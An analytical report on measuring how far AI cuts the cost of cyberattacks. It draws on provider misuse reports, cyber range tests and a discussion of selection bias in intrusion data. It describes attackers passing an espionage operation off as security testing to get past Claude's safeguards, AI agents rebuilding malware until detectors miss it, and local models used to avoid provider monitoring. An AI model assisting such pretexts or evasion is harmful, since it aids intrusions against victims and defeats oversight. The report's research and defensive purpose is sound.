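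Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. It classifies their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. About 67% of the accounts used the company's Claude models to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used them for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network.

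Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. The median account used 16 different techniques. Because these two numbers are so close, there is probably one observation for each technique an account used, however often the account used it. If so, the data show how widely attackers use AI for each technique, but not how much work the model did.

The counts also depend on how finely ATT&CK divides each category. Evading defences was the largest category, but ATT&CK splits it into 64 techniques. An account that used the model for several of these techniques would add several observations, while the same amount of work on a single technique would add one.

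The rarest uses of AI were associated with higher-risk attackers. On Anthropic's risk scale of 0 to 100, the 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from the scale itself, which includes an attack's actual or potential impact, since an attacker already inside a network is likely to score higher on impact. The scale also doesn't measure savings. Still, the gap is a reason not to give lateral movement a low weight just because few attackers use AI for it.

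Attackers seem to be using AI more inside victims' networks. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56%. Requests for help finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk scores.

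### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best record of attackers using AI in every part of an intrusion comes from a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them.

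The table fits Anthropic's account to the kill chain.

| Phase | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once | Chose the targets |
| Weaponization | Found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested them | Built the system that directed the model |
| Delivery and exploitation | Used the exploits to break in | Approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation |
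| Installation, command and control | Created a backdoor account in at least one case | Probably handed lasting access to other teams |
| Actions on objectives | Tried stolen passwords on other systems, then copied and sorted data | Approved the use of the passwords and decided what data to take |

Anthropic estimates from the pattern of activity that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. It reports that finding and exploiting a vulnerability took one to four hours of the model's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. Extracting and sorting a database took two to six hours of the model's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's.

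The time AI saves on a task is the time people would have needed without the model, minus the time they spent with it. Anthropic gives only the second number, so its figures don't show that AI cut the cost of the campaign by 80–90%. For the database, the model saved more than seven and a half hours if a skilled intruder would have needed eight, but at most 55 minutes if one hour would have been enough.

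The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which is easy for a password but harder for a document whose value only an expert can judge.

Mapping networks, trying passwords and sorting stolen data probably became much cheaper. Cheaper sorting would have helped i-Soon, which stole more data than it could sell. The attackers still had to choose targets, approve risky moves, check results and build the system that directed the model. They could reuse that system, so like an exploit, it would cost less per target as they attacked more targets.

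The attackers probably saved less on malware, because they relied mostly on penetration-testing tools that are free with or without AI. Most targets kept them out despite the cheap labour, so a shortage of labour was not the only thing limiting them.

Using Claude also created extra work and risk for the attackers. To use the model for the attack, they had to pass the operation off as legitimate security testing, and Anthropic could monitor what they did. Anthropic banned their accounts and notified victims.

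Guru and colleagues gave the group behind this campaign their maximum risk score of 100. The group stood out for linking its techniques so that the model could carry out most of an intrusion by itself. A count of techniques would not have singled it out, because it used 30 and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

### A zero-day exploit developed with AI

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for managing computers, and criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the vendor about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. The criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered their plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working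 zero-day exploit* (2026).

Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The code's textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and invented severity score are good evidence that a model wrote it. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and that traditional scanners miss it.

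The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Even if AI removed almost all the work of weaponization, the criminals still had to steal or buy a login for every victim. Google doesn't know, or hasn't published, how long the work took or how many attempts failed. The case therefore shows that criminals can get this kind of help, but not how much work it saved them.

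### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. None of the intrusions used Anthropic's strongest models, so the cases may also understate what attackers could do with those models.

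A Russian espionage group had AI agents test whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer did. This automation weakens Hutchins and colleagues' strategy of making attackers pay for new tools, at least where defences look for known malware. Google's experts estimated the cost of each phase of an attack once, so their figures may not include the cost of repeatedly replacing tools, which the automation reduces.

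In another case, people linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Agents may therefore be able to do the kind of work on individual customers that dominated the estimated cost of the SolarWinds attack, although stealing data in bulk is simpler than patient spying.

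Individuals and small groups also attempted a lot. One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organizations and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran automated searches for flaws in network devices. In a month, the searches found more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls possible zero-days, so the number of usable exploits may be much lower.

Some of these attackers didn't pay for the AI. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service. An evaluator who adds a model's list price to the attacker's costs will therefore sometimes overestimate those costs. However, stolen keys take work to find and can stop working at any time.

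Anthropic concludes that attackers now delegate reconnaissance, exploitation, tool development and data processing to AI, while people still choose targets, review results and decide how to make money. The company warns against using autonomy to measure harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. It also claims that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible, but it rests on the investigators' judgement, because they had no comparable group working without AI.

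### The rise in attacks in late 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made them faster and more persistent and let them attack on a larger scale at lower cost. But they were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked.

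In the terms used by Rodriguez and colleagues, the NCSC saw uplift in throughput but not in capability. That fits most of Anthropic's cases, which relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and other familiar weaknesses. It also suggests that much of the recent saving has been in routine labour, which weights based only on the hardest work would leave out.

Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had sounded less certain that attacks were increasing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that vendors were patching far more vulnerabilities than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses more often without making much use of newly discovered ones. The NCSC also didn't quantify the rise, and some of it could come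 from existing attackers switching to AI rather than from additional attacks.

The same problem affects CrowdStrike's widely quoted figure of an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025. The phrase describes the attackers, so the figure may include attacks that didn't use AI. Suppose ten groups used AI in 2024 and nineteen did in 2025, and every group carried out ten attacks a year. Attacks by AI-enabled groups would rise from 100 to 190, or 90%, although no group had attacked more often. Better detection of AI use would also raise the figure. To measure a change in activity, CrowdStrike could follow a fixed list of groups and record whether they used AI in each attack.

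### What providers would have to publish

In surveys, experts estimate what a phase costs without AI. Misuse records show which parts of the work attackers delegate to AI and where people still step in. They also show work that experts might overlook in their estimates, such as rebuilding malware after it is detected or checking a model's output for false claims.

Together, the two kinds of evidence could give an estimate of savings. Google's experts estimated that reconnaissance costs the equivalent of 22 days' work on average. If a provider found that people now spent six days on similar reconnaissance, including time spent checking the model's results, the saving would be 16 days. At Google's rate of $2,000 a day, that is $32,000, minus whatever the attackers paid for the model.

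For a calculation like this, providers would have to publish the following for each phase, as averages over many intrusions, including failed ones:

- the hours people spent instructing the model and checking its work
- the model's running time and cost, and whether the attackers paid for it
- the share of results that attackers went on to use
- the attackers' level of skill, and how long the same work took them before they used AI

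Providers could estimate the first two from their own logs, though they would miss any work done elsewhere. Such averages would not reveal the attackers' methods. A provider would need evidence from victims' networks to find out which results attackers used. Google is well placed to get this evidence because it runs Gemini and owns Mandiant. The time tasks took before AI is the hardest to recover from any log, and for most attackers researchers would have to estimate it by timing people of similar skill on the same tasks.

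## Controlled tests of how far AI cuts the cost of a phase

In a test, researchers can time people and models on the same task, which they can't do with misuse records. Cost shares are of limited use without such timings, because a phase's share of an attack's cost is only the most that AI could save in that phase.

The second number an evaluator needs is the reduction, r:

r = 1 − (cost with AI / baseline cost)

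The cost with AI has to cover everything the attacker spends to get one success. Suppose each attempt costs a dollars to run and takes h hours of a person's time at an hourly wage of w, and it succeeds with probability p. An expert without AI would need H hours. If attackers keep trying until an attempt works, then

r = 1 − (a + hw) / (pHw)

The h hours include instructing the model, watching it and checking its results. Dividing by p adds the cost of the failed attempts.

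### A ten-hour task

As an invented example, suppose that a task takes an expert ten hours, while an AI run costs $20, succeeds one time in four and needs an hour of checking whether or not it succeeds. At Google's rate of $2,000 for an eight-hour day, the expert's work costs $2,500. The cost reduction from using AI depends heavily on what the evaluator counts.

| What the evaluator counts | Cost with AI | Reduction |
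|---|---|---|
| The successful run only | $20 | 99% |
| All four runs | $80 | 97% |
| The successful run and its checking | $270 | 89% |
| All four runs and their checking | $1,080 | 57% |

Only the last row gives the attacker's real cost. The first row can be accurate for a task that almost always succeeds and whose result needs no checking, such as an exploit whose success is obvious.

The reduction also depends on wages. At the average wage in Conti's budget, about $11 an hour, the expert would cost $109 and the AI route $123. The model would still save six hours of work, but it would save money only at wages above $13.33 an hour.

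The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success. If the model instead always solved a quarter of such tasks and never solved the rest, its overall success rate would still be one in four, but a sensible attacker would run it once per task and pay the expert whenever it failed. The average cost would be $2,145, a reduction of only 14%.

### Why success rates are not savings

In early 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 challenges and allowed it 30 commands on each. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate ranged from 40% on challenges that involved staying hidden to 6.25% on exploitation challenges. The model often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations on a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at staying hidden because those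 challenges needed fewer long sequences of exact commands.

Their framework is meant to produce a "cost differential score" based on completion times as well as success rates, but the results they give for Gemini are success rates. Those can't be converted into savings without knowing how long each challenge would take a person. The model could save attackers the most money on the skill it was worst at. Suppose an attempt costs $270, as in the ten-hour example, and attackers can retry. At a 40% success rate, each success costs $675, nearly three times what an expert would charge for a one-hour job. At 6.25%, each success costs $4,320, but if the task is an exploit that would take an expert two weeks, the attacker saves 78%.

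Newer models have a different pattern of strengths. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model had a 100% success rate in both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research and exploitation, but only 52% in evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, 85% and 51% respectively, so evasion barely improved between the two. These scores are not directly comparable with Google's because the challenges differ. Once a model succeeds every time, failed attempts no longer add to the cost, and the cost reduction depends on the expense of running and supervising the model, which a success rate doesn't measure.

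### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, provide better evidence of cost because the attacker has to complete several phases in a row. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built one called The Last Ones, in which the attacker has to steal data from a protected database inside a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this involves reconnaissance, exploitation, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering.

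The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model became the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

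An evaluator can use these results to calculate how much an attacker could afford to spend on each attempt. Twenty hours of expert work costs $5,000 at Google's rate. With a 30% success rate, the model is cheaper than the expert if an attempt costs less than $1,500, including supervision. With a 60% success rate, the limit is $3,000. If an attempt uses all 100 million tokens, those limits are $15 and $30 per million tokens, minus the cost of supervision.

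This calculation understates the value of failed attempts by counting them as worthless. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and a person could sometimes take over where it stopped.

AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, in December 2026. It spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that nobody deliberately planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these times and costs:

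| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, so these costs include some work that an attacker would normally do during weaponization. The figures for GPT-6 Astra leave out runs that did not finish, which an attacker would still pay for.

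To calculate the cost reduction from the model's $168 running cost, an evaluator needs to know how long people would take to break into the same network. If they needed only the 20 hours that AISI estimates for the easier range, the model would cost about 3% as much as their labour. With a full day of supervision at $2,000, the reduction would be 57%. The real reduction is probably larger, because a harder network should take people longer. Any estimate will also go out of date quickly, since the median cost fell by 61% from one model to the next.

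### When supervision becomes the main cost

AISI also has a set of shorter tasks, such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. It timed experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. Six of the tasks take people at least eight hours, though AISI has few human timings for those six. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

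At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, each of these tasks would cost at most $37.50, compared with at least $2,000 for an expert. An hour of checking would raise the cost to $287.50, still about 86% less than the expert's. Checking would make up 87% of that cost, so cheaper models would hardly reduce it.

The amount of supervision a real attack needs is much less certain. Anthropic estimated that it took minutes per task in the 2025 espionage campaign. But when AISI used AI models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform, its engineering, security and cyber teams worked on the search over two weeks. They were defending the system and also fixed what they found, so an attacker might need less time. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model working on an unfamiliar real system needs as little supervision as one working on a prepared challenge.

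### People with and without AI

AISI commissioned the research organization RAND to run a randomized trial to measure what AI adds to a person's own ability. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 participants access to AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants tried three attacks from beginning to end. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

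Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI (55% less time), and technical participants 1.4 times faster (29% less time). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial is compatible with AI saving no time. The comparison also covers only people who finished. If AI helped some slower participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the comparison would understate the time saved.

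Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it sped up every task. Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused had to follow up at least three times.

A few months later, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

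Expressing AI's effect as a percentage saved makes little sense for the harder challenges. A novice who can't finish without AI has no baseline cost to reduce, so the gain is in capability. An attacker who could have hired an expert does have a baseline, the expert's fee, but the trial did not measure it.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a hacking contest in which 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI. In the RAND trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more than technical users. Neither result is conclusive, because the RAND differences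 were mostly not significant, and the contest's teams registered separately as human or AI teams, so those with AI may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, also did the analysis.

### Forecasts compared with results

Experts have tended to underestimate how soon models would pass these tests. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded both trends. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The people Halstead and Righetti surveyed also expected AI to become good at writing exploits later than it did.

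Forecasts about which tasks AI would make cheaper have a mixed record. Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to speed up the search for vulnerabilities, and it has. They also saw significant potential for AI to help with evasion, but GPT-6 Astra still fails at it about half the time. None of these forecasts gives a percentage saved, so they can't be checked against the RAND trial's 55% and 29%. An evaluator could ask experts to predict the hours and spending for a particular cyber range before a model attempts it.

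### Phases these tests leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they include reconnaissance inside the network but not choosing a victim, studying its staff or getting malware to them. In Google's survey, reconnaissance and delivery together had a mean share of 27.5%, and these ranges measure only part of reconnaissance and none of delivery.

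Separate tests of exploit building cover part of weaponization. Command and control is harder to test realistically, because a run that ends within two days can't show the cost of keeping a backdoor hidden for a year. Irregular's evasion score is relevant to that work, but it is a success rate with no accompanying data on human time or cost. For actions on objectives, The Last Ones includes taking the data but not deciding which of thousands of stolen documents are worth reading.

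### How test conditions change the estimate

The table gives the direction in which each condition probably moves the measured reduction, compared with a real intrusion.

| Test condition | Measured reduction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No active defenders | Too high | Defenders would slow people too, but probably slow models more while models are poor at evasion |
| No penalty for setting off alerts | Too high | A noisy attempt is free in a test but can end a real intrusion |
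| Target and first access supplied | Too high for the whole intrusion | AI may save less on the missing work |
| Planted way in | Too high | Every search has something to find |
| Supervision not counted | Too high | The attacker's own time is missing from the cost |
| Limits on tokens, simple software around the model | Too low | Attackers can spend more and build better tools |
| Safeguards switched on | Too low for attackers with unrestricted models | Refusals waste time |
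| Safeguards switched off | Too high for users of public models | Those users face refusals and bans |

Zero Energy has no planted entry point, but it shares several of the other conditions. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In the RAND re-run, one model saved time and money by using progress that another model had left on the target system. Its measured cost would therefore be too low for a fresh target, though real attackers may sometimes find a system that someone else has already broken into.

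The tests don't penalize detection, which could matter more than all the running costs. If using a model raised the chance of discovery by 10 percentage points, and discovery cost the attackers $50,000, their expected loss would rise by $5,000, about thirty times the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. Real targets also resist more often than those in the tests. Most targets in the 2025 espionage campaign kept the attackers out, although the attackers were using an older model.

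AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges. Sperisen and colleagues recommend such tests but warn that they are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A reduction measured against one security team might therefore not hold against another, particularly if the second team also has AI.

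## How detection and selection distort the data

Records of real intrusions contain only cases that somebody noticed, investigated and chose to write about, whereas a controlled test records every attempt, including failures. The reported cases differ from the rest in ways that make some phases look less costly than they are and others more costly.

### From attempt to published report

The table follows 1,000 hypothetical attack attempts through the filters that determine which ones reach a public dataset. The last column shows the direction in which each filter probably shifts the cost shares.

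| Filter | Cases left | What tends to drop out | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,000 | Plans that attackers gave up during preparation | Reconnaissance and weaponization look too cheap |
| Successful | 100 | Attempts that failed at the hardest phase | That phase looks too cheap |
| Detected | 60 | Quiet intrusions | Command and control looks too cheap, because hiding it well keeps a case out of the data |
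| Investigated by one firm | 12 | Victims who can't pay | Exploitation and installation look too expensive, because paying clients have better defences |
| Attributed | 6 | Groups that build new tools for each attack | Weaponization looks too cheap |
| Published | 2 | Familiar methods and obscure victims | Weaponization looks too expensive |

Several filters distort the data on weaponization in opposite directions. Collecting more published reports would not show which error is larger, because every new report has passed through the same filters.

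Some datasets also leave out attacks through their inclusion rules. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) examines whether public information gave warning of 54 attacks on critical infrastructure. The dataset includes only attacks that left at least one visible sign beforehand, so the study can't show how often attackers prepare without leaving any. Its authors warn that their coverage figures are not detection rates for all such attacks.

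Even a case that passes every filter can be missing parts of the intrusion. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) analyses techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK and notes that attackers may have used others that nobody detected or reported. Mandiant describes skilled intruders who clear system logs and disguise their changes to files, which makes it nearly impossible to determine when they stole data. An analyst who counts only the recorded activity will underestimate the work attackers put into the actions-on-objectives phase in those cases.

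### The phase that stops most attackers

Suppose that 100 groups each spend 10 days on reconnaissance and then try to write an exploit. Ten find a usable flaw and finish the exploit in 5 days. The other 90 give up after 50 days. The ten successful groups then each spend 15 days on the rest of the intrusion.

| Part of the work | Share among the 10 successes | Share among all 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
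| Reconnaissance | 33% | 18% |
| Weaponization | 17% | 80% |
| All later phases | 50% | 3% |

Weaponization costs the least of any phase in the successful intrusions here, although it stopped nine in ten groups and took most of the work across all groups. The discrepancy comes from survivorship bias. The groups that completed the phase did so because it was unusually easy for them, and investigators never observe the groups that failed.

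The first column shows the costs that a group that already has a good exploit writer can expect, and the second shows those for a newcomer who doesn't know whether the search will succeed. Google's survey is closer to the first, because all thirteen attacks it covers got far enough to become famous.

### Three ways of sampling dwell time

The rule for deciding which intrusions to count can also change the average in timing data, even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that half of all intrusions last 10 days and half last 300, so the true mean dwell time is 155 days. Suppose also that every intruder does one day of work on command and control for every ten days in the network, plus a total of 20 days of work on the other phases.

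| Intrusions counted | Share lasting 300 days | Mean dwell time | Command and control's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 155 days | 44% |
| Those that start in one year and come to light by its end | 15% | 55 days | 22% |
| Those in progress on one chosen day | 97% | 291 days | 59% |
| Those discovered in one year, when numbers are steady | 50% | 155 days | 44% |

In the second row, a 10-day intrusion comes to light in time if it starts in the first 355 days of the year, but a 300-day intrusion has to start in the first 65. The recorded mean is

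(355 × 10 + 65 × 300) / (355 + 65) ≈ 55 days

Statisticians call this right truncation, and it has misled people studying epidemics. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that people infected with COVID-19 in early 2020 took 3.49 days on average to develop symptoms. Adjusting for infected people who had not yet developed symptoms raised the average to 4.69 days and lengthened the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

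The third row has the opposite error. If one intrusion of each kind starts every day, then 10 short ones and 300 long ones are in progress at any moment, so 300 out of 310 are long. A security company would sample this way if it searched all its customers' networks on one day and later worked out how long each intrusion had lasted. *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies* gives the general formula for this length bias:

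mean among active cases = true mean × (1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example it is 145/155, which gives 291 days.

Counting intrusions by the date of discovery avoids both errors, at least for intrusions that someone eventually discovers. If the number of intrusions of each kind that start each day is constant, the number discovered each day is constant too. Mandiant's annual figures roughly follow this method, because they cover the investigations it carried out in a calendar year.

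The method gives wrong results when the number of attacks is changing. If intrusions double every year, a 300-day case discovered today started when attacks were rarer, so long cases make up only 37% of today's discoveries and the mean falls to 116 days. If the rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 also raised the total number of intrusions, published dwell times for that period will be too short, even if intruders stay as long as before.

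### Which intrusions surface, and how late

Undiscovered intrusions are probably not a random sample of all intrusions. Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, studied attacks by or against the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The delay before an attack became public depended on whether a state was behind it and on whether the attackers stole information, altered it or made it unavailable. Oppenheimer argues that attacks still missing from public reports probably resemble the ones that took longest to surface. They are least likely to be the work of non-state groups or to knock systems offline.

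Nobody can check this directly, because undetected intrusions are missing from the data, but Mandiant's figures for 2025 fit the argument. Attackers themselves told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases. Spies have no reason to tell their victims, so a dataset that pools ransomware and espionage will contain too much ransomware, and its cost shares will be skewed towards how ransomware groups work.

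Even discovered incidents can take years to reach a database. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) measured the delays in a commercial database of more than 100,000 incidents, which include accidents and privacy violations as well as attacks. The victim's first notice came 182 days after the event on average, though the median was 33 days. The incident then took another 836 days on average to enter the database, bringing the combined average close to three years.

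Delays of this length can reverse the apparent trend. Eling and his co-authors looked at the database as it stood in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021. Each time, malicious incidents seemed to have declined recently, because many recent ones had not been entered yet. After a statistical correction, the number was rising much faster than the raw data suggested. An evaluator who compares this year's intrusions with those of five years ago is partly comparing intrusions that were discovered quickly with a more complete set.

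Eling and colleagues used the introduction of American breach-reporting laws to test whether selective disclosure had distorted the recorded losses, and found no strong evidence that it had. The result is reassuring about victims who knew of a breach and might have kept quiet, but not about intrusions that companies never noticed, because the laws couldn't make them report those.

### What security companies see and publish

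A security company mostly investigates attacks on its own clients, so its data depend on who can afford its services and where it does business. The data also depend on what its sensors can detect. Mandiant points out that hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, often can't run standard detection software. Attackers with access to a hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's disk without logging in to the machine. A company that gathers its data from software on laptops and servers would miss much of this activity.

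The company then decides what to publish. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay treat public threat reports largely as advertising for private reports and protection services. They expected companies to favour cases with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. A researcher at one company told them that a case needs something new, such as a zero-day, to get into a public report, a requirement that favours intrusions with expensive weaponization.

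They tested whether companies neglect attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and non-profit groups, who can seldom pay for protection. They collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 (4%) made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets.

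The reported locations were skewed too. Apart from three operations in Egypt, the companies reported no attacks on civil society in Africa or South America. Independent centres reported twelve in Africa and six in South and Central America, although they published far fewer reports. When companies attributed such an attack to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran in 88% of cases.

Attacks on civil society might be rare, so a low percentage doesn't prove neglect. Better evidence of neglect comes from the coverage of APT28, a Russian military hacking group. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of its phishing campaigns, just behind governments at 24%, and 36% in another. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on the group mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority.

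Maschmeyer and colleagues admit that their data can't prove that commercial motives cause the gap, and that independent centres have their own bias towards civil society. One of them, Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto group whose investigations supply all three of the study's detailed cases. But none of this explains why so many company reports on APT28 leave out one of its main groups of targets.

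One of those cases shows how selection can distort cost data. Citizen Lab's *Spying on a Budget* (2018) describes a phishing operation that targeted Tibetan activists, and possibly government agencies in South and Southeast Asia, for 19 months. The operators registered 172 web domains and copied the login pages of services such as Gmail to collect passwords. They broke into at least two accounts without an exploit. The servers, domains and other infrastructure cost a little over $1,000.

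Citizen Lab thinks labour cost more than the infrastructure, because the operators seem to have done nearly everything by hand, but it doesn't estimate the hours. If one person worked two hours a day for about 400 working days, the labour would cost $200,000 at Google's rate of $2,000 a day, or about $9,000 at the average wage in Conti's budget. Either way, most of the money went on patient, repetitive work that would fall mainly under reconnaissance and delivery in Google's survey.

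No company had reported this operation before Citizen Lab did, and none followed up on it. Six months later, the security company Recorded Future reported on a campaign in which the same group used more sophisticated methods. Anyone who relied on company reports would have learned of the group only after it started spending more on its tools.

Citizen Lab could map the operation partly because the operators were careless. They reused a few email addresses and phone numbers and left one server badly configured. A more careful group with the same budget might have gone unnoticed.

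### What AI providers' logs miss

AI companies can record failed attempts, which is an advantage over victims' reports. But they miss misuse that looks like ordinary work, and they can't monitor models that attackers run on their own computers. Security Buzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* reports that models advertised as having fewer safeguards were downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days, according to the security company ThreatDown. This shows that attackers who want to avoid a provider's monitoring have many alternatives, but it doesn't measure criminal use, because the count doesn't show how many people downloaded the models or why.

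Security tools on a victim's network may still catch an attack that used a local model. They would record what the attacker did there, but not the prompts, the failed answers or the time the model saved. If attackers move to local models, providers could record a fall in misuse while the use of AI in attacks keeps rising. The tasks that attackers most want to hide, such as building new malware, might disappear from providers' logs first.

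Evidence from attackers' machines can fill part of this gap. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses prompts that Cisco's Talos team collected from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. These logs cover several companies' products and can include misuse the providers missed. They also have a selection problem, because they come only from attackers whose machines Talos could observe, and the analysis covers only cloud-based models.

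*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that public knowledge of AI cyberattacks depends on very few sources, and that these may get worse. It lists two cyber ranges that models have almost mastered, occasional incident reports, and AI companies' counts of the vulnerabilities their models find. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy supports the paper's concern about ranges.

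### Corrections and their limits

Comparing sources with different blind spots can give a rough estimate of how many intrusions are missing from the data. Suppose one company records 100 intrusions in a region, another records 80, and 20 appear on both lists. If the two companies find cases independently, the first probably finds about a quarter of all intrusions, because it found 20 of the second company's 80. The total would then be about 400, of which about 240 appear on neither list.

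Real sources are rarely independent. The estimate will be too low if both companies mostly catch careless attackers, because they will overlap more, and too high if they serve different countries, because they will overlap less. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) summarizes research by Bouwman and others, who found very little overlap between two paid services' technical indicators for 22 hacking groups. That suggests each service detects only a small part of the activity, but false positives also reduce overlap, and another study in the same summary found many of them in such data.

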